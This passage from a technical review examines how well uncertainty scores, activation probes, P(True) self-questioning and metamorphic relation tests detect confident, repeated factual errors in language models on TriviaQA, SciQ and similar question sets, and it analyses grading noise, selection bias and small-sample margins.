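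The effect on AUROC follows from a derivation by Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If grading mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1).

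In the example, a is 1 and b is 100/140, or 0.71, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.92 would appear to have one of 0.80. That drop is nearly as large as the one Tan and colleagues measured for the probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Faulty references could explain their result, but the share of spurious errors in their data is unknown. A study has to rule out this explanation.

Grading mistakes that correlate with a detector's score are worse than those that don't, because they can change the ranking of detectors. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of grading answers, on four models and four datasets. The main cause of the correlation was length. Longer answers have a lower total probability and also score lower on some common measures of word overlap, so a detector can flag a long answer and a grader can mark it wrong even if it is true. Under these measures,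 counting the characters or tokens in an answer was competitive with other detectors. When language models did the grading, counting came last.

Language models also agreed best with human graders. Four people marked each of 450 answers, but they were instructed to treat the reference as authoritative and ignore their own knowledge. Their agreement therefore shows that the judge models compared answers with references well, but not whether the references were true. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found one disagreement between their grader and human annotation in 300 cases, which supports the grader, but they report no separate check of the TriviaQA or SciQ references.

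In that study, Llama-3.1-70B grades all the answers. For one of the four models under test, it also supplies activations to one of the detectors. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model in both roles could inflate a detector's score, though they expect the effect to be limited because such judges make few mistakes.

*Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) found incorrect, outdated and incomplete reference answers in question sets built on knowledge graphs. In one set, the reference for where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005". The reference for the current president of Peru is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. FreebaseQA, which the audit notes for its high accuracy, has 98.7% correct answers. Even a fault rate of 1.3% would cause about 10 of the 800 correct answers in the example to be marked wrong, and 9% of the apparent errors would then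 be correct answers.

TriviaQA and Natural Questions also contain faulty reference answers. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) removed questions whose answers change over time or were evidently incorrect from both datasets, but kept some reference answers with factual errors and graded against them.

Incomplete reference answers can distort measured recall more than false ones. *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework* (2021) examined 25 predictions that counted as wrong on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several valid answers. Of these, 5 were wrong, 13 were right but worded differently from the reference, and 7 were valid answers missing from the reference list. The sample is tiny and the dataset is unusually difficult, so the proportions don't carry over to trivia questions. A modern judge model would probably accept most of the 13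 reworded answers, but it would still reject the 7 missing ones if it relied on the list.

Simhi and colleagues checked 40 apparent errors by hand and found that one was essentially correct. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 13%. They also sampled from errors in general, and the rate is probably higher among confident ones, for the reason given above. The rate that matters for recall is the one among confident errors, and none of these checks measures it for TriviaQA or SciQ. The most direct remedy is to research every confident error by hand, without relying on the reference answer, which is tedious but feasible for a few dozen or a few hundred errors. Estienne and colleagues used manually curated labels for a subset of TriviaQA, but for answers in general rather than confident errors.

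### Selecting errors with the score under test

If two detectors each miss half of all errors, independently of one another, they are equally good. But on the errors that the first one misses, the first has a recall of zero and the second has a recall of 50%. Testing on the errors that the second one misses reverses these figures, so the apparent difference between the detectors comes entirely from how the errors were selected.

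Selecting confident errors by agreement among a model's sampled answers distorts the measured recall of semantic entropy, which detects errors by disagreement among sampled answers. If both steps use the same samples, semantic entropy's low recall follows from how the errors were selected, and only the other detectors' scores provide new information.

Using fresh samples for the test weakens the connection, but semantic entropy would then catch some "self-consistent" errors only because they had passed the fifteen-sample test by luck. If an error with a probability of 0.9 per draw passes that test, ten new samples will still include a different answer 65% of the time.

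Detectors related to the selection score are also at a disadvantage, though a smaller one. Two of the mitigation methods that Simhi and colleagues rate with the CM-Score use the variety of sampled answers and the average improbability of the samples. Both are closely related to semantic entropy and token probability, which helped to select the errors. Part of any gap between these methods and a probe therefore comes from how the errors were selected. A fairer comparison would select errors with one score and leave that score and related ones out of the ranking, or repeat the ranking under several selection rules.

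### Fitted thresholds and small samples

Choosing the threshold that works best on the test answers makes any detector look better than it is. For example, *DECK* found 35 errors and 202 correct answers in the high-agreement, high-confidence cell for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. If a detector scored these answers at random, its recall at the best threshold would exceed its false-alarm rate by about 10 percentage points on average.

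A threshold set on separate data avoids this bias but is still uncertain. If it flags the riskiest 5 of 100 correct answers in that data, its false-alarm rate on new answers could plausibly be anything from 2% to 10%. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 and normally distributed scores, recall would be 18% at a 2% false-alarm rate and 44% at a 10% rate.

Recall is also imprecise when measured on few errors. A recall of 50% measured on 35 errors has a 95% margin of about 17 points either way. With 100 errors, the margin is 10 points. Holding out data for testing widens the margin because it leaves fewer errors to measure. Li and colleagues reserve 20% of each dataset for the test, and a fifth of 35 errors is 7, which gives a margin of roughly 37 points.

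Comparing two detectors on the same errors helps because only the errors on which they disagree affect the difference in recall. But 35 errors are still too few to separate detectors with similar recall. Suppose one detector catches 22 and the other 18, with seven errors caught only by the first and three only by the second. Two equally good detectors would split ten disagreements at least this unevenly about a third of the time by chance.

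Reducing the margin of error to 5 points takes about 385 confident errors. At Llama-3-8B's rate of confident errors in *DECK*, collecting that many would take about 5,500 questions instead of 500. TriviaQA is large enough, and Simhi and colleagues started with 70,000 questions in their experiments on certainty.

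## How much do uncertainty scores and hidden-state probes recover?

Tan and colleagues ran the same detectors separately on repeated (self-consistent) and varying errors. For each model and question set, they made one subset with only repeated errors and another with only varying ones, matching the number of errors and the number of correct answers across the two. The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model.

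Each cell below gives the AUROC on self-consistent errors first and the AUROC on varying errors second:

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Token probability | Probe trained on the other question set | Probe trained on the same question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.63 / 0.82 | 0.73 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.52 / 0.92 | 0.62 / 0.85 | 0.74 / 0.90 | 0.79 / 0.93 |
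| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.45 / 0.91 | 0.54 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SciQ | 0.54 / 0.88 | 0.55 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.44 / 0.91 | 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.79 / 0.92 | 0.85 / 0.96 |
| Mistral-12B, SciQ | 0.36 / 0.82 | 0.59 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.87 |
| Mistral-12B, TriviaQA | 0.45 / 0.91 | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.69 / 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.91 |
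| Mean | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.91 |

On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy does no better than chance, and token probability does only slightly better. The probes do clearly better than both, but they, like P(True), the self-questioning score in the same comparison, are less accurate on self-consistent errors than on varying ones.

These figures are not recalls, but recall can be estimated from the mean AUROCs by assuming that risk scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a probe trained on the same question set would catch about 34% of self-consistent errors, compared with about 24% for a probe trained on the other set, 8% for token probability, and 5% for flagging answers at random. The probe trained on the same question set would catch about 60% of varying errors.

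### How far the selection rule explains the failures

Semantic entropy was practically certain to fail on the self-consistent subset, because that subset contains only errors that all 16 answers repeat.

The good results on varying errors are also partly due to selection. That subset contains only errors where the 16 answers did not all agree, which is the kind semantic entropy is designed to detect. The gap between 0.46 and 0.88 mostly reflects how cleanly the agreement test sorted the errors. It is weak evidence of how well semantic entropy would do on an ordinary mix of errors.

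Token probability is less clear-cut, because the rule requires the meaning to repeat but not the wording. Suppose a model always answers that the gas is hydrogen but words this in eight equally likely ways. The meaning has a probability of 1 but each wording only 0.125, so a low token probability could expose an error that agreement misses. *DECK* calls these errors Knotted. One-word answers allow little variation in wording, so some loss of AUROC was to be expected.

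Token probabilities detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.63 for Llama and Mistral, but only 0.46 to 0.55 for the two Qwen models. The 0.46, for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, means that a random self-consistent error had more probable wording than a random correct answer slightly more than half the time. Token probabilities also worked less well for Qwen on varying errors, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.75 compared with 0.74 to 0.86 for the other two models, so the weakness isn't specific to self-consistent errors.

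The selection rule doesn't use activations, so it didn't guarantee that the probes would do worse. The drop in their mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.81 therefore reflects something about the errors themselves. A plausible explanation is that probes partly detect the model's uncertainty when errors vary, and there is less uncertainty to detect when errors repeat. But faulty reference answers could produce a drop of similar size, and Tan and colleagues' data can't separate the two explanations.

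### Stronger models and pooled scores

The models in that comparison are small. *DECK* includes two larger commercial models and reports, for each, the best of six agreement scores and the best of five token-level scores. These are AUROCs on all errors together, confident or not:

| Questions | Score | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Agreement | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
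| TriviaQA | Token-level | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| HaluEval | Agreement | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| HaluEval | Token-level | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| PopQA | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| PopQA | Token-level | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

*DECK* concludes that detection gets harder as models grow, and links this to a larger share of Entrenched errors, which repeat with high confidence. The TriviaQA and HaluEval rows fit that account. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.46 on repeated errors and 0.88 on varying ones. With those values, the share of errors that are repeated would have to rise from about 17% to about 55% to lower the pooled AUROC from 0.81 to 0.65. This is only a rough guide, because the models and scores differ.

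PopQA is an exception to this pattern. Agreement scores worked better on it for the two larger models than for Llama-3-8B, and token-level scores worked best for GPT-4o. Many PopQA questions are about obscure subjects, on which even a strong model often gives a different wrong answer each time it is asked.

Grading mistakes could also explain the decline on TriviaQA. A stronger model makes fewer real mistakes, so correct answers that the grader wrongly marks as errors make up a larger share of its apparent errors. That pulls every detector's AUROC towards 0.5.

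### Claims in longer answers

A long answer can contain a repeated error in one sentence and a varying one in the next, so a detector has to score individual claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) scored claims with semantic entropy in a study of how one fabrication leads to another. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters responded to factual prompts on 401 topics. A Claude model with web search then split each response into claims and marked each claim as supported or unsupported.

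To score an unsupported claim, Chakrabarti took 25 responses by the same model to the same prompt. An entailment model sorted them into three groups: those that imply the claim, those that contradict it and those that do neither. The score is the entropy of this three-way split, which is at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The test compares the first unsupported claim in a response with the unbroken run of unsupported claims that follows it:

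| Model | Mean entropy, first claim | Mean entropy, following claims | Number of first claims | Number of following claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Mean entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the claims that followed, which were nearly four times as numerous. Chakrabarti concludes that detectors based on a model's own uncertainty are "blind" to most fabrications. On this account, the model is uncertain when it begins a fabrication but continues fluently once it has written the false text.

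Measurements of individual tokens support the first half of this account. In Qwen3-8B, the entropy of the next-token distribution was 0.57 nats just before the first unsupported claim, 1.39 at its first token and about 0.63 afterwards. Across the four models, the excess entropy halved in less than one token. Some of this spike may occur because the start of a name or date is hard to predict, even in a true claim. Averaging a score over a whole response would still dilute such a short signal.

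The table has no column for supported claims, so it gives neither a recall nor an AUROC. A score of 0.17 would still be a useful warning if supported claims averaged 0.05, but it would be useless if they also averaged 0.17. Chakrabarti's extremely small p-values don't resolve this, and they were also calculated as if claims from the same response were independent.

A more serious problem is that this version of semantic entropy can't distinguish a claim that the model repeats from one that it makes once. If 24 of the 25 responses imply the claim and one doesn't mention it, the entropy is −(0.96 ln 0.96 + 0.04 ln 0.04) ≈ 0.17. If one response implies the claim and 24 don't mention it, the entropy is the same, because the formula depends only on the sizes of the groups. The mean for the following claims in Qwen3-8B is also 0.17.

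The second case may well be common, because a claim late in a response elaborates on what came before it, and a new response to the same prompt may never get to that subject. Many of the low scores could therefore belong to claims that the model almost never repeats, which aren't confident errors if confidence is measured by sampling agreement.

*DECK* proposes measuring the share of samples that contain or imply the claim. This would tell the two cases apart, since the share is 96% in one and 4% in the other, but the paper's own experiments use only short answers. SelfCheck-Prompt, which uses a language model to judge whether the other responses support a claim, should also separate them. Chakrabarti implemented it on the same 25 responses but published no results.

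Chakrabarti also gives a theoretical argument for blindness. For each candidate token, let δ be the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, minus the logarithm of the probability that a stronger model assigns. Averaged over the model's own choices, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ].

The second part, which Chakrabarti calls risk, depends by definition on the stronger model's probabilities for every candidate, so nobody can calculate it from the weaker model alone. The weaker model's uncertainty could still be a good indicator of risk, since two quantities can rise and fall together even if neither determines the other. Both rise at the start of a fabrication, but the weaker model's entropy then decays with a half-life of under one token, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 tokens for the spread of δ. The case that uncertainty misses risk therefore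 depends on these measurements, which cover a few tokens after one kind of event.

### What a probe takes as input

In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer's activations for one token form a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant. Training adjusts w and b on answers with known labels and leaves the language model as it was. Besides the type of classifier, the designer has to choose a layer, a token position and a label to predict.

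Tan and colleagues used a small neural network instead of a linear formula. They took the activations at the last token, after the model had written its answer, from whichever layer did best on validation data. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, took the activations at the last token before the answer begins. Their probe can stop a model before it answers, which saves the computation needed to generate one, but it can't use the answer's words.

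A probe of this kind can succeed by recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong. If a model gets 80% of questions about minor medieval bishops wrong, a probe can learn to flag every question on that subject, and it will catch errors the model repeats as well as errors that vary. But it will also flag the 20% that the model gets right, and what it learned about bishops won't help on a question set that doesn't cover them.

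Tan and colleagues' transfer results are consistent with some learning of this sort. When the probe is trained on the other question set, mean AUROC drops from 0.81 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, but only from 0.91 to 0.89 on varying errors. They take this to mean that self-consistent errors are especially hard to detect across subjects. Mistral was an exception on self-consistent SciQ errors, where its transferred probe did about as well as the one trained on SciQ (0.78 against 0.77).

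Their design also helps the probes in a way that ordinary use would not. They trained one probe on self-consistent errors and another on varying errors. In the first training set, every wrong answer is unanimous but some correct ones aren't, so a probe could learn to treat signs of uncertainty as evidence of a correct answer. To estimate the possible gain, we can reverse the semantic entropy score so that higher entropy predicts a correct answer. This raises its AUROC from 0.46 to 0.54 on average, and from 0.36 to 0.64 in the most extreme pairing. The probes did better than the reversed score in all eight pairings, so they must use other information too.

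In practice, both kinds of error occur, and the reversed rule would make detection worse on answers that vary. A single probe trained on a natural mixture of the two would have a harder task, and its AUROC on self-consistent errors could be lower than the values in the table.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a model's own hidden states don't contain enough signal to detect self-consistent errors. Their experiment is too narrow to establish this, because it tested only one small network on one token from one layer. Adding a second model's activations raised AUROC on these errors in every pairing. This shows that more signal was available, but not how much unused signal remained in the first model's activations.

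### Why the training label matters

The label determines what a probe has reason to separate. Consider the ten answers below, all with a semantic entropy of zero:

| Label the probe learns to predict | Seven correct answers | Three wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High or low semantic entropy | Low | Low |
| Right or wrong | Right | Wrong |

Only the second label trains a probe to tell the two groups apart. A probe trained on the first label may still separate them to some extent by accident, for example if the three wrong answers have activations that resemble those of less certain answers.

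Phillips and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the same activations. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of 1,000 questions: TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and MedicalQA, which turns multiple-choice medical exam questions into open ones. The table gives the mean AUROC over the four models, on all errors:

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Probe trained on entropy | Probe trained on correctness |
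|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BioASQ | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| MedicalQA | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The probe trained on the correctness label did better on two of the three sets and equally well on the third. Neither probe matched semantic entropy on average, though it needs ten extra samples and the probes need none. Each set had only 150 test questions, so differences of a few points for a single model could be chance. The table also pools confident errors with other errors, so it doesn't show whether the correctness label helps detect the confident ones.

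### Different scores at zero entropy

The most relevant evidence is a plot of semantic entropy against correctness-probe score for Qwen3-4B's answers on TriviaQA. A large group of answers has an entropy at or very close to zero. The group includes both correct and wrong answers, and their probe scores vary widely. Phillips and colleagues observe that the wrong ones often have higher risk scores.

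The spread alone proves little, because any score with some random noise would also spread out answers that tie at zero entropy. The probe helps only if it tends to rate the wrong answers as riskier, and Phillips and colleagues describe the plot but report no AUROC or recall for this group. Across all answers, Qwen's probe had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy (0.89 against 0.84). The difference could come from a real advantage on zero-entropy answers or from a better ranking of the rest.

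They also report that the two scores are only moderately correlated, with rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 for the four models, and infer that each captures something the other misses. That is plausible but not certain, because two noisy measurements of the same uncertainty would also correlate only moderately.

Qwen may not be typical either. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B (0.88 against 0.81) and Ministral-8B (0.82 against 0.75), and the two methods tied at 0.75 for Gemma-3-4B. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the best detector depends heavily on the model.

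A system that declines to answer when the risk is too high can't use semantic entropy to choose among answers in the zero-entropy group. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have an entropy of zero and 80 of the 400 are wrong. The strictest threshold that lets anything through accepts all 400, with an error rate of 20%. A looser threshold adds answers that are probably worse. If the operator wants an error rate of 10%, the only option with semantic entropy is to answer nothing. A probe that ranks the 400 answers even moderately well can let the system accept only some of them, at an error rate below 20%.

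Phillips and colleagues found such a floor for Ministral-8B on BioASQ. With the entropy-based scores, including token probability and the entropy-trained probe, the error rate among accepted answers stayed above 15% unless the system declined nearly every question. Token probability has no large group of tied scores, so its floor must instead exist because many of the answers with the most probable wording were wrong.

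A probe alone isn't clearly a safer choice, however. Phillips and colleagues set thresholds on one part of the data for target error rates between 5% and 30%, then measured the actual error rates on another part. On TriviaQA, the gap between target and actual rates, averaged over the four models, was 6.1 percentage points with the correctness probe and 8.4 with semantic entropy. On BioASQ, the probe's gap was larger, at 21.5 points compared with 10.9 for semantic entropy. They got the most consistent gains by adding the probe's score to an entropy score rather than using the probe alone.

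### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

The errors in *HACK* differ because the model answered the same questions correctly under another prompt. Simhi and colleagues used the CM-Score to measure the share of confident errors that each method prevents. They tested the two uncertainty methods, which use the variety and the improbability of sampled answers, and an ordinary linear probe on the 15th layer, which makes the model abstain when it predicts an error. They also tested a version of the probe trained with extra copies of confident errors, which raised the share of these errors in the training data to 65%.

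Averaged over six models, the probe with altered training data prevented the most confident errors, followed by the ordinary probe, the two uncertainty methods, and the methods that only change the prompt. Simhi and colleagues report that altering the training data improved on existing methods by 1% to 5%.

How much each method's performance drops on confident errors is as informative as the ranking. The uncertainty methods prevented many errors overall but far fewer of the confident ones. The ordinary probe did almost as well on confident errors as on the others.

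The uncertainty methods drop partly because Simhi and colleagues used closely related scores to select the confident errors. They did not use the probe in the selection, so the selection does not explain the probe's stability.

This stability seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that probes lose about 0.1 AUROC on repeated errors, but the two results may involve different kinds of error. If a model can produce the right answer under another prompt, its activations may still represent that answer while it writes the wrong one, and a probe could detect the conflict. A model that gives the same wrong answer 16 times to a plain question may have no right answer to represent. The successful steering experiments in *HACK* are consistent with this explanation, since they corrected more of the errors that the model made despite having the knowledge to answer correctly.

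Other differences could matter. The thresholds in *HACK* are relative, so some of its "certain" errors have a first-token probability not far above 0.5. These may be easier for a probe to detect than errors that still count as certain after a sixteen-answer test. Unlike AUROC, the CM-Score depends on the threshold at which the model abstains.

That dependence makes the gain from extra training examples hard to interpret. Repeating confident errors in the training data can improve the ranking of answers by changing the weights w. If it also raises the proportion of wrong answers in the data, it raises the constant b, and the probe flags more answers of every kind. For example, raising the proportion from 50% to 65% increases the log-odds of an error by ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62. An answer that the ordinary probe would give a risk of 35% then moves to 50%, even if the ranking hasn't improved. A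 fair test would compare the two probes at the same false-alarm rate.

Even if the whole gain is real, it is small, so a shortage of confident errors in the training data doesn't seem to be what limits ordinary probes. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that fully preventing these errors remains difficult.

Training a probe on data from the model it will check may matter more. Simhi and colleagues report that a probe trained on a generic set of examples was worse at detecting a model's errors than one trained on that model's own answers. Even models that know the same facts make mistakes on largely different questions, so labels from one model are a poor substitute for labels from another.

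Probes did transfer between prompts. In a separate experiment, Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on errors from one type of preamble, such as a persona, and tested them on another, such as a demand for accuracy. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, these classifiers scored less than 5% below those trained and tested on the same type. Results were similar for the other models and for Natural Questions. The test covered all errors the models made despite knowing the answer, whether or not they were confident.

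This transfer is also easier than the one between SciQ and TriviaQA. The questions came from the same source each time, and for any two types of preamble, 29% to 47% of all the errors occurred under both. Unless the split kept questions used in training out of the test set, a classifier could be tested on errors it was trained on.

### A probe's layer and unanswerable questions

On the unanswerable questions that *DECK* took from SelfAware, agreement and token-level scores were close to useless for all three models. No token-level score had an AUROC above 0.51. *DECK* attributes this to the models confidently repeating fabricated answers, which leaves no variation for the scores to measure.

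The same work tested whether the information was still present in Llama-3-8B's activations. A linear probe on the last layer did no better than chance. The result was the same with and without 4-bit quantisation, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, so compression wasn't the cause. But a probe on an intermediate layer picked up a weak signal.

This is probably because the model converts the last layer's activations directly into next-token probabilities, so they mostly represent what to write next. The activations before a confident fabrication may therefore look much like those before a confident true answer. Earlier layers can still contain information about the question that has no effect on the next word. Tan and colleagues chose the layer on validation data, and Phillips and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, so neither had to commit to a layer that might have lost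 the signal.

It is unclear how far this result applies to ordinary factual errors. Every question that *DECK* selected from SelfAware is unanswerable, so whether a response is right depends on whether the model declined to answer, not on whether a stated fact is true. The result also comes from only one 8-billion-parameter model. Still, it shows that a probe's failure on one layer is poor evidence that a model's activations contain no sign of an error.

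## Do follow-up questions and relation tests expose an error the model repeats?

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking a different question about the same fact might expose the error, while repeating the original question can't. For example, if a model always answers that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen, a user can ask it whether that answer is true, or whether the fumes would burn. Unlike probes, these tests need no labelled training data or access to the model's activations. Their weakness is that the same model answers the follow-up questions, so those answers may be wrong too.

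### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True) is the simplest form of self-questioning. In the version Tan and colleagues tested, the prompt gives the model its own answer and two options, A for true and B for false, and the score is the probability the model assigns to "A". The test requires one extra pass through the model and no repeated sampling, but it needs access to token probabilities.

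P(True) can differ from the probability of the answer's own words because the model chooses only between "true" and "false", rather than among all possible answers. A model with little data on a minor bishop may repeat "York" as his birthplace because no other town is more probable, yet it may give "true" a probability of only 0.6 when asked whether York is correct.

Tan and colleagues measured P(True) on the same repeated and varying errors as the uncertainty scores and probes. The last column compares it with the probe trained on the other question set:

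| Model and questions | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, varying errors | Lead over the transferred probe on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.63 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 0.62 | 0.76 | −0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SciQ | 0.53 | 0.67 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.85 | −0.08 |
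| Mistral-12B, SciQ | 0.66 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| Mistral-12B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.06 |

The mean AUROC on self-consistent errors is 0.66. Assuming normally distributed scores again, the estimated recall at a 5% false-alarm rate is about 15%, and ranges from 6% for the worst pairing to 24% for the best. The estimate for token probability was about 8%.

P(True) comes close to the transferred probe on TriviaQA, where the mean gap is 0.03, but not on SciQ, where it is 0.14. It beats the probe only with Mistral on TriviaQA, partly because the SciQ-trained probe had its lowest AUROC there. Still, P(True) needs no training, so it is a reasonable choice for trivia questions when nobody has labelled any of the model's answers.

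These figures may understate how well P(True) separates confident errors from confident correct answers, because the comparison also includes correct answers that the model gives inconsistently. Those answers probably get a lower probability of "true".

P(True) also works much better on some models than on others. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured it on six reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On TriviaQA, its AUROC for all errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.83. The lowest figure, for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, means that wrong answers tended to get a higher probability of "true" than correct ones. For Qwen2.5-14B without written reasoning, the AUROC for all errors was 0.86, compared with the 0.71 that Tan and colleagues found on self-consistent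 errors alone. The two studies used different graders and sampling, but a user who saw only the figure for all errors would overestimate how well P(True) detects errors the model repeats. On the unanswerable questions in *DECK*, P(True) was no better than chance.

### Prompts that ask for reflection

In *HACK*, a self-reflection prompt and null-shot prompting, which refers the model to a section of examples that isn't there, ranked last on the CM-Score. Both methods did well on some general measures, but their performance dropped more than any other method's on confident errors. Simhi and colleagues plot these results without listing the values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gap.

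The result seems worse than Tan and colleagues' AUROCs for P(True), but a reflection prompt typically produces a verdict, while P(True) is a graded score. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.80 for a typical confident error and 0.95 for a typical correct answer. A threshold of 0.9 separates them well, but a model that outputs the more probable verdict labels both answers true. Its recall is then zero, even though the probabilities differ enough to tell the answers apart.

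The comparison is also not quite even, because the methods weren't all tested on the same models. The prompting methods need a model that follows instructions, so Simhi and colleagues ran them only on the three instruction-tuned models, but ran the other methods on the three base models as well. Instruction-tuned models give their wrong answers with higher probability than base models do, which may make those errors harder to correct through prompting. Null-shot prompting doesn't have the model check anything, so its poor score is not evidence against follow-up questions.

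### Four follow-ups to one false answer

In a relation test, each follow-up answer that doesn't fit the original one counts as a violation. Here is how four follow-up questions would work on the claim that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen:

| Relation | Follow-up question | Answer that fits | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which gas escapes from an open bottle of concentrated hydrochloric acid? | Hydrogen | Hydrogen chloride |
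| Reversal | Which concentrated acid gives off hydrogen when its bottle is open? | Hydrochloric acid | No acid does |
| Negation | Is it true that the gas is not hydrogen? | No | Yes |
| Entailed fact | Could a flame set light to the gas? | Yes | No |

A violation shows that two answers can't both be true, but not which of them is false. If a model correctly names hydrogen chloride and then wrongly calls it flammable, the test casts doubt on a correct answer. If the model gets each follow-up wrong 5% of the time, independently, then asking ten follow-ups will produce at least one violation for 40% of its correct answers. A practical test therefore has to require several violations before it flags an answer, which lets some errors through.

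Some relations are also unreliable for certain facts. "Who recorded 'The Climb'?" has one answer, but the reversed question, "Which song did Miley Cyrus record?", has dozens. A test that expects "The Climb" back will flag other correct answers as violations.

A model that has learned a false sentence can pass the first three relation tests by matching that sentence in a new form, but to pass the fourth it must also have learned a second false claim that agrees with the first. For example, safety sheets for hydrochloric acid describe it as non-flammable, and a model may have learned this from text that never mentions which gas escapes. Entailed facts are therefore the most promising way to expose an error that the model repeats however the question is reworded, but somebody has to work out what the answer entails.

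### MetaQA

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) presents a relation test called MetaQA. In software testing, a metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's output should behave when its input changes. Testers use such rules when they don't know the right output for any single input.

MetaQA first has the model give a short answer as a full sentence. The model then writes several restatements of that sentence, using synonyms or swapping subject and object, and several negations. It judges each of these in a separate query, answering "Yes", "No" or "Not sure". A restatement judged "No" or a negation judged "Yes" scores 1, "Not sure" scores 0.5, and a verdict that fits the original answer scores 0. The risk score is the average, and MetaQA flags the answer if this score reaches 0.5.

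Suppose there are five restatements and five negations. The model accepts four restatements and rejects one. It rejects three negations, accepts one and is unsure about the last. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/10 = 0.25, so the answer passes. The negations are needed because a model that agrees with everything would score 0 on restatements alone, and every answer it gave would pass. With the negations included, it would accept all ten sentences and score 0.5.

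These steps cover only part of the table above, because MetaQA never asks the model to produce a new answer and doesn't test entailed facts. Its inversion rewords the claim rather than asking a new question, turning "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan" into "The sport with the highest popularity in Japan is baseball". In effect, MetaQA repeats self-questioning on different wordings of one claim.

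Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, which samples more answers to the original question and measures how many fail to support the first one. They used 1,582 questions from TruthfulQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Averaged over the question sets, MetaQA's recall was 14 to 43 percentage points higher than SelfCheckGPT's, depending on the model, and its precision was 4 to 11 points higher. These figures cover all errors, not just confident ones.

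Both methods used a threshold of 0.5, which need not produce the same false-alarm rate. For GPT-4o, the published precision, recall and error rates are enough to work out how often each method flagged a correct answer:

| GPT-4o | Wrong answers | MetaQA: recall / false-alarm rate | SelfCheckGPT: recall / false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 148 of 817 | 46% / 3.6% | 22% / 3.0% |
| HotpotQA | 172 of 610 | 58% / 7.3% | 47% / 8.2% |

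On TruthfulQA, MetaQA caught twice as many errors at nearly the same false-alarm rate, so the difference doesn't come from a looser threshold.

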